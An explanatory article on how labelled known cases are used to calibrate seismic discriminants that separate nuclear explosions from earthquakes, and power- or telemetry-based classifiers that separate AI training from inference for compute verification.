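# Ground-truth calibration data for seismic discrimination and for AI workload classifiers

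## What does calibrating on known cases mean?

Seismic discrimination uses recordings of ground motion to decide whether an event was an underground explosion or an earthquake. Governments rely on it to watch for secret nuclear tests. AI workload classification is a similar but much newer practice. An outside party records a physical trace of a computer chip, such as the current it draws, and uses it to decide whether the chip was training an AI model or doing something else. Proposals for international limits on large training runs depend on someone being able to do this without relying on the chip owner's word.

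Telling explosions from earthquakes, or AI training from inference, requires known cases as well as theory. To learn what an explosion looks like at a particular station, seismologists need a recording of an event whose cause they already know from another source. This independent knowledge is called ground truth. It includes the event's location as well as its cause, and seismologists grade it by how closely they know the epicentre (GT5 means within five kilometres, at 95% confidence). A label is the class someone assigns to a recorded case, such as "explosion" or "training". Calibration means using labelled cases to set the corrections and cut-off values for unlabelled ones.

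### Explosions and earthquakes

An underground explosion pushes rock outward in every direction, mainly producing compressional waves, or P waves, which move the ground back and forth along the line of travel. An earthquake is a sudden slip along a fault, which produces strong shear waves, or S waves, that shake the ground across the line of travel. The first P motion from a blast also points away from the source at every sensor, while its direction from a slipping fault depends on where the sensor is (Malovichko, 2012, *Discrimination of blasts in mine seismology*). Real explosions do make some S waves, and how they make them remains partly unclear, according to Walter, Dodge and colleagues (2018) in *Body-Wave Methods of Distinguishing between Explosions, Collapses, and Earthquakes*. Seismologists therefore trust their discriminants (measured quantities whose values differ between explosions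 and earthquakes) largely because these measures have worked on past events.

The older of the two main discriminants compares body-wave magnitude (mb) with surface-wave magnitude (Ms). mb is measured from the first few seconds of the P wave, at periods of about a second or less, and Ms from slower waves that run along the Earth's surface, at periods near 20 seconds. For the same mb, an explosion has a much smaller Ms than an earthquake. The National Research Council's *Research Required to Support Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty Monitoring* (1997) explains this mainly by size and duration. A fault ruptures over a plane far larger than the cavity an explosion makes, and the rupture takes longer, which favours long-period waves. A symmetrical outward push also excites surface waves poorly. The Council compares Kearsarge, an American nuclear explosion in Nevada, with an earthquake at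 nearby Yucca Mountain, both recorded in Pasadena, California. Their local magnitudes, which depend on short-period motion, were 5.6 and 5.7, yet the earthquake's surface wave was about ten times larger. In the numerical models in *Physical basis of mb:Ms and variable magnitude methods for earthquake/explosion discrimination*, the difference in frequency content accounts for about half a magnitude unit of the separation. Below an mb of roughly 4.0 to 4.5, the 20-second waves are usually too weak to measure. *Towards a physical understanding of the mb:Ms Event Screening Criterion* also notes that North Korea's first three announced tests had a higher Ms than other explosions of similar mb.

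For smaller events, seismologists use the P/S ratio, the amplitude of an event's P waves divided by that of its S waves, usually measured at stations some hundreds of kilometres away. Walter and colleagues illustrate it with two Nevada events of magnitude 5.7, the Atrisco nuclear test of 1982 and the Little Skull Mountain earthquake a decade later, both recorded at the same station about 300 kilometres away in Utah. Between 4 and 8 Hz, the earthquake has a strong Lg wave (S energy travelling through the crust), and the explosion has none. Walter, Matzel and colleagues (2007), in *Empirical Observations of Earthquake-Explosion Discrimination Using P/S Ratios*, compared neighbouring explosions and earthquakes at test sites from Nevada to North Korea and found poor separation near 1 Hz and good separation above about 3 Hz. The ratio fails for a few very deeply buried Soviet tests, and at local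 distances single stations disagree widely, according to *Investigating the Effectiveness of P/S Amplitude Ratios for Local Distance Event Discrimination*. Earthquakes only two kilometres down at Rock Valley, Nevada, produced signals like those of explosions, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Desert shake up*. Pennington, Walter and colleagues (2025), in *The Rock Valley Direct Comparison*, describe a plan to set off a chemical explosion at the same depth and place and record it on the same stations, so that any remaining difference in the signals should come from the source.

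### Training and inference, and where to measure them

A current AI model is a very large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. Training changes the parameters, and inference runs the model without changing them.

Training repeats the same three steps many times. In the forward pass, the chip runs a batch of data through the model and scores the error of its output. The backward pass then calculates the gradients, which show how a small change in each parameter would change that error. Finally, the optimiser update uses the gradients to alter the parameters. Inference has only the forward pass. Rahman and Tajdari (2026) point out in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* that the backward pass takes about twice the computation of the forward pass. Training on a piece of text therefore takes about three times as much computation as running the model over it. The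 optimiser update is short and takes little computation by comparison, but Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) found in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* that it makes training stand out most. They expect the chip's memory traffic to limit this step, leaving the arithmetic units underused and the current briefly low.

Inference with a language model has two phases, prefill and decode. Prefill processes the prompt many tokens (word fragments) at a time and uses the chip's arithmetic units heavily. Decode generates the answer one token at a time; it is limited by memory speed and draws less power. Because prefill is a large forward pass, it briefly loads a chip much as the first step of training does. A classifier calibrated only on decode may therefore fail to recognize prefill as inference.

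Large training runs make a building's power draw rise and fall in a regular rhythm. Each batch is spread over many chips, which must share their gradients before the next iteration can start, so thousands of chips compute together and then wait together. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) gives this coordination as the main difference from inference, where separate batches don't need to be closely linked. During the training of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, the power swings reached tens of megawatts.

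A verifier, the party that checks what the chips run, could tap into all this at three points.

Chip telemetry is the readings a chip reports about itself. Rahman and Tajdari used nine of these readings, including power, temperature, memory use and utilisation, taken once a second from NVIDIA's GPUs (the processors that do most AI computing). The readings cost almost nothing to collect and require no access to the model or its data. But the operator running the chips also controls the software that reads them out, so it could forge the readings or replay old ones unless the hardware prevents it.

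A current probe clamps around the supply cable of a single chip. Gargiulo and Kulp used a Rogowski coil, a loop that senses the magnetic field of a changing current, and sampled it ten million times a second in five-second recordings. The verifier can own the probe, and it is fast enough to resolve the steps within an iteration. But it measures one quantity instead of nine, and someone needs physical access to the chip and has to protect the probe from tampering.

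The least intrusive option is a power meter for a whole facility. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, looked for the rhythm of training, roughly one cycle a second, and concluded that a meter needs to sample at least twice a second and average over no more than half a second. A slower meter smooths the cycle away. Even a good meter measures only the combined power of the main job, smaller jobs and the building's steady overhead. The rhythm also drifts because each iteration lasts until the slowest chip finishes. The meter can detect a regular schedule, but other work with a similar rhythm would trigger it too. This evidence all comes from simulated power traces, so it needs confirmation at a real facility.

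### A threshold set on twenty cases

Whatever the sensor, the verifier gets a number for each recording and flags the recording as suspicious if that number is above a threshold. The detection rate is the share of target cases (here, training) that the verifier flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of other cases that it flags.

Suppose a verifier measures how far a chip's power swings within a second, using labelled recordings with invented figures. Ten recordings of inference show swings of 22, 24, 27, 29, 32, 34, 37, 41, 45 and 56 watts, and ten of training show swings of 53, 62, 66, 68, 71, 74, 77, 81, 85 and 92 watts. No threshold separates them perfectly, because the largest inference value (56) is above the smallest training value (53). A threshold of 60 would miss one training run, and a threshold of 50 would flag one inference job. The verifier would rather investigate an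 inference job than miss a training run, so it picks 50.

Then the operator installs new chips or new software. Twenty more recordings arrive, again half training and half inference. The swings are either all 20 watts larger than before or all 20 watts smaller.

| Recordings, threshold at 50 watts | Training flagged | Inference flagged | Errors in 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The twenty calibration cases | 10 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 1 |
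| Every value 20 watts higher | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 6 |
| Every value 20 watts lower | 6 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 4 |

The upward move produces a burst of false alarms, so the verifier will notice that something is wrong. The downward move causes fewer errors but is worse, because the false alarms stop and the system misses four training runs, so it seems to the verifier to have improved. In both cases, training and inference are exactly as distinguishable as they were at the start. A threshold of 70 in the first case, or 30 in the second, would bring the errors back to one in twenty, but the verifier can only find those values with labelled recordings from the new population.

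A distribution shift is a difference between the cases used to calibrate a classifier and the cases it is later used on. It can occur even when the equipment stays the same. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) built references from about four minutes of decode on a single day. On the same chip, these references wrongly flagged an average of 11% of the rest of that run and 29% of decode from other days. The same problem arises at mines, where Malovichko advises recalibrating a blast detector when the firing technique, the blasting hours or the natural seismicity changes.

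The usual defence is a held-out test, which keeps one kind of case out of the calibration data and then measures the errors on it. The choice of what to hold out matters more than the number of recordings. Two five-second stretches of one training run are nearly identical, so a test that puts one in the calibration set and the other in the test set mostly measures whether the classifier has memorised the run. Rahman and Tajdari therefore never split a run between the two sets, and in a harder test they left out all the data from one GPU model at a time. Gargiulo and Kulp held out language models instead. Good results on an unfamiliar GPU are weak evidence that a classifier will work on an unfamiliar language model, and held-out tests don't measure errors from changes that nobody thought to hold out.

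### Three things called calibration

People in both fields use the word for three different operations, and a system can pass one and fail another.

One is correcting for the path the signal took. The standard formula for body-wave magnitude at a single station contains such corrections:

mb = log₁₀(A/T) + B + S

A is the amplitude of the ground motion and T is its period. B corrects for the depth and distance of the source, and S corrects for the effect of the station; seismologists estimate both from past events. Without such corrections, magnitudes from different places are not comparable. The National Research Council quotes formulas that give a one-kiloton explosion an mb of 3.87 at the Nevada Test Site and 4.45 at the East Kazakhstan site, because the rocks respond to the blast differently and the mantle below absorbs different amounts of the wave. P/S ratios need their own path corrections,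 which Walter and colleagues (2007) estimate from earthquakes alone. Power readings also depend on the path from the chips to the meter. The meter has a gain and averages over a window, and the power supplies along the path may filter out part of the workload's rhythm.

Setting the decision threshold, as in the example with twenty cases, is a separate operation that often involves several measurements at once. Malovichko selects representative sets of blasts and ordinary mine tremors, computes the average and spread of four features in each set, and combines them into a single score that is positive when a new event looks more like a blast. Kimpson uses a simpler rule on a score for unfamiliar activity. He records permitted work on a separate day and sets the threshold so that 5% of those recordings exceed it. This target false-alarm rate holds only as long as later work resembles that day's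 work. On his test day, the rate for decode was 0.6%.

In the remaining sense, from statistics and machine learning, a classifier's probabilities are calibrated if they match observed frequencies. Among recordings given a 90% chance of being training, about 90% should turn out to be training. Rahman and Tajdari describe their classifier's output as a calibrated probability, and point out that a regulator looking for secret training can act on a low probability while a cloud company waits for a high one, without either refitting the classifier.

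A classifier's calibrated probability that a recording is training depends on how common training was among the labelled cases. If a classifier is calibrated on equal numbers of training and inference recordings, a reading scored as 90% likely to be training is nine times as likely to come from training as from inference. At a facility where one recording in a hundred is training, the odds for the same reading are 9 to 99, so only one in twelve recordings with that score would be training. The detection and false-alarm rates at any given threshold stay the same, because the chips and signals haven't changed. Collections of labelled workloads can contain a high share of training because their makers want examples of it (867 of the 1,404 runs that Rahman and Tajdari recorded were training). A verifier who wants to read the output as a probability therefore also needs an estimate of how common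 training is likely to be at the facility.

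## Where did the known explosions and earthquakes come from?

Seismologists can know what an event was without knowing exactly where it happened. Yang, North and colleagues report in *Worldwide Nuclear Explosions* that France confirmed 175 nuclear tests in Polynesia between 1966 and 1991 and published their times but no coordinates. Seismologists can also use a dense network of seismometers to locate a small nearby event within a few kilometres and still not know whether a quarry or a fault caused it.

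When seismologists know where an event happened, they can measure how long its waves took to reach each station and correct their travel-time tables, which helps them locate later events more accurately. When they know the source type, they can calibrate a discriminant. Location, including depth, also helps identify the source, because nobody can bury a bomb twenty kilometres down. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT), which prohibits all nuclear explosions, lists location and depth first among the seismic measurements for screening events (CTBTO, 2023).

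### How an event earns its GT level

The GTX scale grades only the accuracy of an event's location. A GT0 event is usually an explosion with a surveyed position. GT1 and GT2 events are typically explosions, mine blasts or rock bursts, according to the International Seismological Centre's *Preliminary Ground Truth (GT) reference events (Proposed)*. Analysts either match them to marks in satellite or aerial images or locate them with seismometers inside the mine. Most GT5 events are earthquakes, which seismologists locate from the arrival times of seismic waves. They trust the location if the stations are close to the event and surround it.

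GT5 depends on seismology, but on different recordings from the ones it helps to calibrate. The location comes from stations within 150 kilometres. The event must also appear at a station at least two degrees (about 220 kilometres) away, whose recording is the one that needs correcting.

The main public collection is the reference list of IASPEI, the international association for seismology, which the Centre maintains in Britain. Its seismologists revised the entry rules in Gallacher, Garth and colleagues (2025), in *Revising the Seismic Ground Truth Reference Event Identification Criteria*. Their main complaint concerned ΔU, a measure of how unevenly the stations surround an event:

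ΔU = (4 / 360N) × Σ |aᵢ − (uᵢ + b)|

N is the number of stations, and aᵢ is the compass direction from the event to station i, in degrees. uᵢ is the direction that station would have if all N were evenly spaced, and b is the offset that gives the two sets of directions the same average. ΔU is 0 if the stations are perfectly evenly spaced and 1 if they all lie in the same direction. The old rules required ΔU to be below 0.36.

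More data can make ΔU worse, so a seismologist could turn a failing event into ground truth by deleting readings. For a magnitude 3.4 earthquake in New Zealand in 2018, 32 nearby stations reported readings and ΔU was 0.293, so the event qualified. Another 114 stations were within range but had reported nothing. Adding them would fill some of the gaps around the event, yet ΔU would rise to 0.465 and the event would fail.

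Gallacher and colleagues replaced ΔU with the Cyclic Polygon Quotient (CPQ). They mark each station's direction on a circle, join the marks into a polygon, and divide its area by the circle's. Extra stations can only enlarge the polygon. Three evenly spaced directions give a CPQ of 0.41, just above the new minimum of 0.4.

| What the rules test | Old criteria (2009) | New criteria (2025) |
|---|---|---|
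| Spread of stations | ΔU below 0.36 | CPQ of at least 0.4 |
| Largest gap in direction after removing any one station | Below 160° | At most 210° |
| Nearby readings to fix the depth | A station within 10 km | A station within 10 km, or five stations reporting both P and S waves |
| Depth | Calculated, not assumed | Calculated, and at most 35 km |
| Longer half-axis of the error ellipse | At most 5 km | At most 5 km |

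The new rules rely heavily on the error ellipse, the area on the map that should contain the epicentre, here at 90% confidence. The older rules guarded against clusters of stations that share the same travel-time error. The Centre's current location program allows for those shared errors when it calculates the ellipse, so the Centre's seismologists argue that the entry rules can be looser.

They tested this on 133 explosions with independently known positions, relocating each one many times using random selections of stations. Of 124,811 successful relocations, 5,393 had an ellipse small enough for GT5, and only 151 of those (2.8%) were more than five kilometres off. But the stations in that group were unusually well spread, with a CPQ above 0.9, so the test provides little evidence about events that barely meet the criteria. When they applied only the new CPQ and gap limits to the explosions,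 93.2% of the qualifying relocations were within five kilometres, slightly below the 95% expected for GT5, though the full criteria also require a small ellipse.

Depth is harder to check because the test explosions were all close to the surface and the team had no reliable set of deeper events with known depths. The team requires the program to find a depth but sets no limit on its error. In 1999, experts hosted by NORSAR, a Norwegian seismology institute, compared the events in the bulletin of the treaty's prototype data centre with locations found by local and national networks. The 90% ellipses contained the true location less than 90% of the time, and the stated depth uncertainties were also unreliable. Analysts had to allow for these errors when they screened events, which made location and depth less useful for ruling out explosions, according to NORSAR's *Recommendations for Seismic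 Event Location Calibration Development* (1999).

### A longer list with few explosions

The International Seismological Centre's old reference list had 12,278 events from 1959 to 2020, according to its page *Legacy Ground Truth (GT) reference events*. The new list has 80,730 and runs to 2022. The Centre added about 75,000 events, removed 3,724 that fail the new criteria, and left out 2,216 that an older method had located in groups. The removed and omitted events remain available in the old list. The Centre called the new list preliminary while it awaited IASPEI's approval in September 2025, and its page for the old list now describes the new one as the latest version.

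Most of the growth comes from the looser criteria. Among 47,161 well-recorded events from 2018 to 2020, 1,799 met the old criteria and 8,742 meet the new ones. The additions also cover some regions that previously had no reference events.

Few of the entries are explosions. The Centre doesn't publish a count, but its other figures put a rough upper limit at 6,338, which is under 8% of the new list. That is the number of events left from the old list after subtracting both groups of removed events. These remaining events include the nuclear and chemical explosions that the Centre took over from earlier databases, as well as rock bursts, mining tremors and older GT5 earthquakes. The events added to the new list are typically shallow earthquakes.

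The evidence supports only "typically", because none of the new criteria tests what caused an event. A quarry blast beside a dense network could meet all of them if the program found a depth for it. Maher, Glasgow and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing natural sources from anthropogenic events in seismic data*, warn that researchers can mistake vibrations from human activity for natural ones, and that the risk becomes more pressing as automated detection spreads. The longer list should help a great deal with travel times, but for calibrating a discriminant it adds many probable earthquakes and hardly any known explosions.

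### Nuclear tests that governments confirmed

The best labels for nuclear explosions come from the governments that set them off. Yang and colleagues listed 2,041 explosions from 1945 to 1998, one of them disputed, and recorded the source of each label. The list includes atmospheric and underwater tests and the two bombs dropped on Japan, so only part of it is useful for studying underground explosions.

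| Country | Explosions listed | Confirmed | Basis for the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1,032 | 1,032 | |
| Soviet Union | 715 | 715 | |
| France | 198 | 175 | 17 early tests in the Sahara; 6 recorded in the Pacific in 1995–96 |
| United Kingdom | 45 | 42 | 3 atmospheric tests in an American government publication |
| China | 45 | 32 | 13 detected by seismometers at the Chinese test site |
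| India and Pakistan | 5 | 0 | Satellite images, seismic recordings and news reports |
| Unknown | 1 | 0 | Disputed event of September 1979 |

About 98% of the labels thus have official or similarly authoritative confirmation. But Yang and colleagues call the 13 Chinese events probable tests, and that label is based on seismic detection at a known test site. This is good evidence, but using these events to show that seismology can recognise explosions is partly circular.

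Sources that confirmed an event's type rarely gave its precise location. The official American list gave dates, place names and yield ranges, but it had coordinates for only six events until a revision in December 2000 added them for every test. Other publications had already given the locations of American underground tests up to 1973 to within about 100 metres, and their times to within five thousandths of a second. The Soviet list, which the Russian ministries released in 1996, had no coordinates, but Soviet scientists had published them in 1989 for 96 underground explosions at Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan, also to within about 100 metres. For the peaceful nuclear explosions that the Soviet Union set off for industrial and scientific purposes, most locations are accurate to within a kilometre, but some only to within 10 or 25 kilometres.

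China published no authoritative times or locations for its nuclear tests. Analysts estimated them from seismic recordings and satellite images, to within about five kilometres in most cases. Locations for the better-recorded French tests at Mururoa are about as precise. Many entries in lists of explosions draw on more than one source, so an official date can appear with someone else's estimate of the location. Bergkvist and Ferm, in *Nuclear Explosions 1945-1998*, often had to combine several sources for the date, time, place and yield of a single explosion. Yang and colleagues warn that some errors are likely with so much data, and they don't guarantee that every event they list was a nuclear explosion.

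A catalogue entry is also of little use for calibration unless a station made a usable recording of the event. In *Global Nuclear Explosion Discrimination Using a Convolutional Neural Network*, Barama, Williams and colleagues (2023) trained a classifier to sort P waves into earthquakes, underground nuclear explosions and noise. They say good recordings of the explosions are scarce because the countries that signed the CTBT no longer test. Unlike earthquake recordings, which accumulate every day, the set of nuclear recordings grows mainly when somebody finds or repairs an old one.

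### Quarries, mines and local experts

Mines and quarries still set off explosions all the time, and somebody on site knows about each one. For *CSS Ground-Truth Database*, an early attempt to use this knowledge, Grant, Coyne and Ryall (1993) collected regional recordings of 82 events whose type someone had confirmed using more than seismic observations. They asked experts in each area for the details and recorded the document or person behind each label.

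The events in the database limit what anyone can calibrate on it. It has 11 earthquakes and 15 quarry blasts from Vogtland in the Czech Republic, 25 earthquakes from a single swarm off northern Norway, and 31 tremors caused by copper mining in western Poland. Vogtland is the only region with both earthquakes and explosions. Any difference between the Czech blasts and the Norwegian earthquakes could come from the rocks the waves passed through as easily as from the source. The 15 blasts are the only explosions in the database, and none is nuclear.

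*Ground Truth Collections for Explosions in Northern Fennoscandia and Russia* (Harris, Ringdal and colleagues, 2021) describes a much larger project, which covered the main mines within 500 kilometres of ARCES, a group of seismometers in northern Norway. The researchers gathered details of 1,118 explosions on Russia's Kola Peninsula and had recordings for about 700 of them. In September 2002 they set up two lines of temporary stations, running from the Khibiny mines in Russia to the north of ARCES, to see how discriminants change with distance.

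Their early results show that "explosion" can be too broad a label. Surface mines fire many charges in quick succession, using up to hundreds of tons of explosive. The underground mines also fire compact shots of a few tons with only one or two short delays, which are the closest thing there to a single well-buried explosion. P/S ratios differed significantly between the surface blasts and the compact shots. A threshold set on surface blasts alone could therefore be wrong for compact underground explosions, which a secret nuclear test would probably resemble more closely. A useful mine record includes the size, depth and firing pattern of each blast as well as its time.

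A recording can be mislabeled even when the mine's record is correct. If the log gives only an approximate time, someone has to decide which signal came from the blast, and could pick a tremor from the same mine. The experts at the 1999 meeting suggested putting a recording instrument close to the mine to get accurate times. They also wanted governments to ask mining companies for details of the charges, starting with mines whose blasts are detected by more than one station in the treaty's network.

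Where there is no blast log, researchers can infer an event's label from its surroundings. *Seismic Event Identification* (Alfaro-Diaz, Kintner and Carmichael, 2025) combines waveform features with the locations of known earthquakes, test sites and mines to calculate the probability of each event type. This method can label a whole catalogue automatically, but the labels are weaker for calibration because they partly depend on the waveform itself. It is also easy to mistake a natural earthquake beneath a mine, or a secret test there, for a mining blast.

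### Explosions set off for calibration

A team that fires its own charge knows the explosion's place, depth, time and size, so the label is very unlikely to be wrong. The experts at the 1999 meeting thought such calibration explosions were necessary. The CTBT's protocol limits an on-site inspection to 1,000 square kilometres, so they wanted seismic locations at least that precise. They expected that in some parts of the world the existing data would fall short of this, even if more of it were collected, and that calibration explosions were the only other source. These could be set off on land or in water, where a smaller charge is enough.

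These explosions may not closely resemble nuclear tests. They use chemical explosives, and a shot in a lake may be excellent for measuring travel times without showing what a nuclear explosion in granite looks like. Some shots are used to study the explosion source itself. *Experiments Differentiate Between Underground Nuclear Tests and Earthquakes*, in Mobility Engineering, describes the American Source Physics Experiments, a nine-year series of shots at different depths and sizes. Such experiments need money, explosives and a site where they are permitted, so they tend to add a few very well-documented cases in a few places.

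### What treaties asked for and what states supplied

The strongest legal right to calibration data came from the Threshold Test Ban Treaty (1974), in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to hold no underground nuclear weapon test above 150 kilotons. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation describes it as their first agreement to share data on their nuclear testing. The treaty entered into force only in December 1990, after the two countries had agreed on a detailed verification protocol and tried out each other's methods in the Joint Verification Experiments.

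The protocol required each side to send the other basic facts about its larger tests at least 200 days ahead. These included the date, the depth to the nearest ten metres, the rock type, the level of the water table, and the location to the nearest minute of latitude and longitude (a minute of latitude is about 1.9 kilometres). Each side also had to report the planned time at least 48 hours before the test and the actual time, to a tenth of a second, afterwards. If the other side chose to take measurements or inspect the site, it also received the rock's density, porosity and wave speed.

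For tests above 50 kilotons, the verifying side could measure the yield itself, either with sensors in a separate hole near the bomb or from seismic stations on the testing side's territory. The sensors in the hole tracked the shock wave as it spread through the ground. This gave a yield that did not depend on distant seismic recordings and could therefore be used to calibrate those recordings.

The two governments also planned for a shortage of suitable tests. If one side held fewer than two tests above 50 kilotons in any of the treaty's first five years, the other could use the shock-wave method on two of that side's largest tests that year. From the sixth year, the guarantee fell to one test a year, but opening a new test site restored it to two for another five years. The protocol's stated aims were to build confidence and improve each side's own monitoring. If a test had an unusual layout,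 which might make the shock-wave method less reliable, the verifying side could demand a reference test with a standard layout. It could then measure the reference test's yield in the ground and compare the signals from the two tests recorded at a distance.

These rights applied only to tests at least 200 days after the treaty entered into force, so from the end of June 1991. The last test on the official Soviet list was in 1990, and the last on the American list was in September 1992. The United States therefore had no Soviet tests to measure under the protocol, while the Soviet Union, and then Russia, had just over a year of American tests.

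The CTBT bans nuclear tests, but Part III of its protocol provides for voluntary notices of chemical explosions of 300 tonnes or more (TNT equivalent) fired as a single blast. The compact shots in the Khibiny mines are far below that threshold. A notice should give the explosion's place, time, layout and purpose, and the amount and type of explosive. States may also choose to arrange calibration explosions with the treaty organisation, or tell it about suitable blasts planned for other reasons.

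In practice, the commission preparing for the treaty also asked states for precise details of past nuclear and large chemical explosions, well-located earthquakes, travel-time models, and geological maps. By 1999 the prototype data centre had the catalogue of all 2,041 nuclear explosions and a separate database of events graded from GT0 to GT25. National data centres had also contributed lists of events from their own networks, but with little information on how accurate the locations were.

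Three years later, the commission was still asking for calibration data. NORSAR's *Seismic Event Location Calibration* (2002) reports on a meeting of 66 experts from twelve countries, where new calibration work was presented by American-funded consortia, contractors of the treaty organisation, and other research teams. The lists of reference events had grown considerably. Using Soviet explosions and about 90 regional stations, researchers had reduced the median error ellipse for those explosions to 200 square kilometres, against a target of 1,000. But checking the data was much harder and slower than expected. The experts also complained that restrictions on the treaty network's recordings were holding back the scientists who were supposed to calibrate it.

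Participation was low in areas such as Africa. The experts proposed staff exchanges and support for temporary stations to record aftershocks, which are a good source of precisely located events. These recordings would provide known earthquakes but no explosions to compare them with.

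## Why were seismic discriminants calibrated region by region?

Most known nuclear explosions took place at a handful of test sites, but a secret test could happen anywhere. A threshold set at one site can fail elsewhere because the rock differs, either around the bomb or along the waves' path to the station. Seismologists can correct for much of the difference in the path by measuring earthquakes, but those measurements don't reveal how the rock around a bomb will respond to the explosion.

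### How the path changes the ratio

A seismogram recorded within about 2,000 kilometres of an event contains several distinct P and S waves. Pn and Sn travel mainly through the top of the mantle, while Pg and Lg travel through the crust. A P/S ratio compares a P wave with an S wave, such as Pn with Lg.

All of these waves weaken as they spread over a larger area, which seismologists call geometric spreading. The rock also absorbs and scatters some of their energy, which is called attenuation. Its strength depends on the rock's quality factor, Q, which is high where little energy is lost. The share of a wave's amplitude that survives attenuation is

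e^(−πfR / Qc)

where f is the frequency, R the distance and c the speed of the wave. S waves are slower than P waves, so they lose more over the same distance if Q is the same for both. An earthquake's P/S ratio therefore tends to rise with distance.

At 7 Hz, an earthquake recorded 600 kilometres away in Nevada would have a Pn/Lg ratio about six times that of an identical earthquake recorded 300 kilometres away. This estimate uses the spreading and attenuation values that Walter, Rodgers and colleagues use for Nevada in *LLNL Identification Program*, and typical speeds of 7.9 kilometres a second for Pn and 3.5 for Lg. A threshold set on the nearer earthquakes could easily flag the farther ones as explosions.

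Correcting for distance is often not enough, because Q varies from place to place. Pasyanos and Walter (2009) show this in *Improvements to Regional Explosion Identification using Attenuation Models of the Lithosphere*, using recordings from NIL, a station at Nilore in Pakistan and one of the few at regional distance that recorded India's nuclear test of 11 May 1998. An earthquake close to the Indian test site produced strong S waves at NIL. An earthquake in Kyrgyzstan produced weak ones, because the crust north of the station absorbs S waves heavily, so its recording looked like that of an explosion.

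The Indian test's Pn/Lg ratio between 1 and 2 Hz fell in the middle of the earthquakes' ratios, so no threshold could have separated it from them. Some paths, such as those through oceanic crust, block Lg, so analysts have to use a different S wave there.

### The MDAC correction

The standard remedy is the magnitude and distance amplitude correction (MDAC), which Taylor, Velasco and colleagues (2002) describe in *Amplitude Corrections for Regional Seismic Discriminants*. It predicts how large each wave would be if the event were an ordinary earthquake of the same size at the same place, and then removes that prediction from the measurement. The predicted amplitude A₀ of one wave is the product of a source, a spreading, a site and an attenuation term. In logarithms, the terms add up:

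log A₀ = log S(f) + log G(R) + log Site(f) − (πR / Q₀c) × f^(1−γ) × log e

The last term is the attenuation formula from above, with Q allowed to vary with frequency as Q₀f^γ. The source term is a simple model of an earthquake's spectrum:

S(f) = S₀ / (1 + (f/fc)²)

The spectrum is flat at low frequencies, with level S₀, and decreases above the corner frequency fc. Larger earthquakes have a higher S₀ and usually a lower fc.

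| Term | What it describes | Where its value comes from |
|---|---|---|
| S₀ | Strength of the source at low frequencies | The event's own seismic moment |
| fc | Frequency above which the source weakens | The event's moment, and a stress value fitted to earthquakes |
| G(R) | Geometric spreading | Earthquakes recorded at the station, or earlier studies |
| Q₀ and γ | Attenuation along the path | Earthquakes recorded at the station, or a map of attenuation |
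| Site(f) | Effect of the ground at the station on each wave | Earthquakes recorded at the station |

Analysts start with earthquakes from one source region that were well recorded at one station, and measure the P and S waves of each in several frequency bands. They also need each earthquake's seismic moment, a measure of size based on the area of the fault, how far it slipped and the stiffness of the rock. The original procedure could estimate the moment from mb, which required fitting two more coefficients.

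The revised version, MDAC2, uses the coda, the tail of scattered waves that follows the main arrivals. Walter, Rodgers and colleagues report in *Regional Body-Wave Discrimination Research* that the coda gives an accurate moment from as few as one station. According to *A Revised Magnitude and Distance Amplitude Correction (MDAC2) Procedure*, using the moment directly also reduces the bias that upper-mantle differences introduce through mb.

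A computer then tries many combinations of stress, spreading and attenuation to find values that match the earthquakes' spectra and leave no trend with magnitude or distance. Walter and colleagues put more weight on removing the trends than on matching every spectrum perfectly. They also require all the waves from one event to share the same moment and stress, so the model can't fit strong P waves and weak S waves as if they came from earthquakes of different sizes.

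The stress value matters because it can vary widely between similar earthquakes. In the Little Skull Mountain sequence in Nevada, the fitted stress ranged from 196 bars for the main earthquake to 20 bars for a small aftershock. A model with one fixed stress fitted the main earthquake well but the aftershocks badly.

For a new event, analysts calculate the predicted amplitudes from its moment and distance. The corrected ratio is

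log (P/S)corrected = log (AP / AS) − log (A₀P / A₀S)

where AP and AS are the measured amplitudes of the P and S waves, and A₀P and A₀S are the predictions for an earthquake. An earthquake should score about 0. An explosion should score higher, because it produces more P relative to S than the earthquake model predicts. If the measured ratio is six times higher than usual merely because the event is farther away, the predicted ratio is also six times higher and the two cancel.

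The fitted model still treats the whole region alike. To allow for local differences, analysts measure how far earlier earthquakes in each area departed from the model's predictions. They interpolate between these errors with a statistical method called kriging to map extra corrections for each wave and frequency band. Earthquakes are enough for all of these corrections, but analysts still need explosions to measure how many explosions a given threshold would miss.

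Pasyanos and Walter tested how much the corrections help at NIL. They first mapped attenuation using the amplitudes of regional waves along about 12,000 paths. The earthquakes' uncorrected Pn/Lg ratios had a typical scatter of 0.65 in log units, or a factor of 4.5. Removing the trend with distance reduced the scatter only to 0.62. Correcting with the attenuation maps reduced it to 0.37, a factor of 2.3, and clearly separated the Indian test from the earthquakes.

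A single explosion is enough to show that the correction can work, but not to estimate a detection rate. The maps also covered only 1 to 2 Hz, while P/S ratios generally work better at higher frequencies, where there were fewer data to map. Much of the remaining scatter was between earthquakes in the same area, which suggests causes other than the broad structure of the crust, such as location errors or differences in stress.

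A distance correction also left a large scatter in Pg/Lg ratios in western China, according to *Statistical Analysis of Irregular Wave-Guide Influences on Regional Seismic Discriminants in China*. In another test at NIL, described in *Identification in Western Eurasia*, Walter, Rodgers and colleagues combined MDAC2 with kriging and used several ratios at once. When thresholds were set so that equal shares of earthquakes and explosions were misclassified, the full procedure's error rate was about a tenth of that for the best single uncorrected ratio.

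### Different rules in Nevada and central Asia

The Nevada Test Site was the easiest place to develop discriminants because it had many known explosions and some earthquakes nearby. Taylor, Sherman and Denny (1988), in *Spectral discrimination between NTS explosions and Western United States earthquakes*, used 64 explosions and 72 earthquakes recorded at four stations around the site. They tested a spectral ratio, which compares a single wave's energy at low frequencies (here 1–2 Hz) and high frequencies (6–8 Hz). The ratio misclassified 4% to 33% of events at single stations and worked best on the Lg wave.

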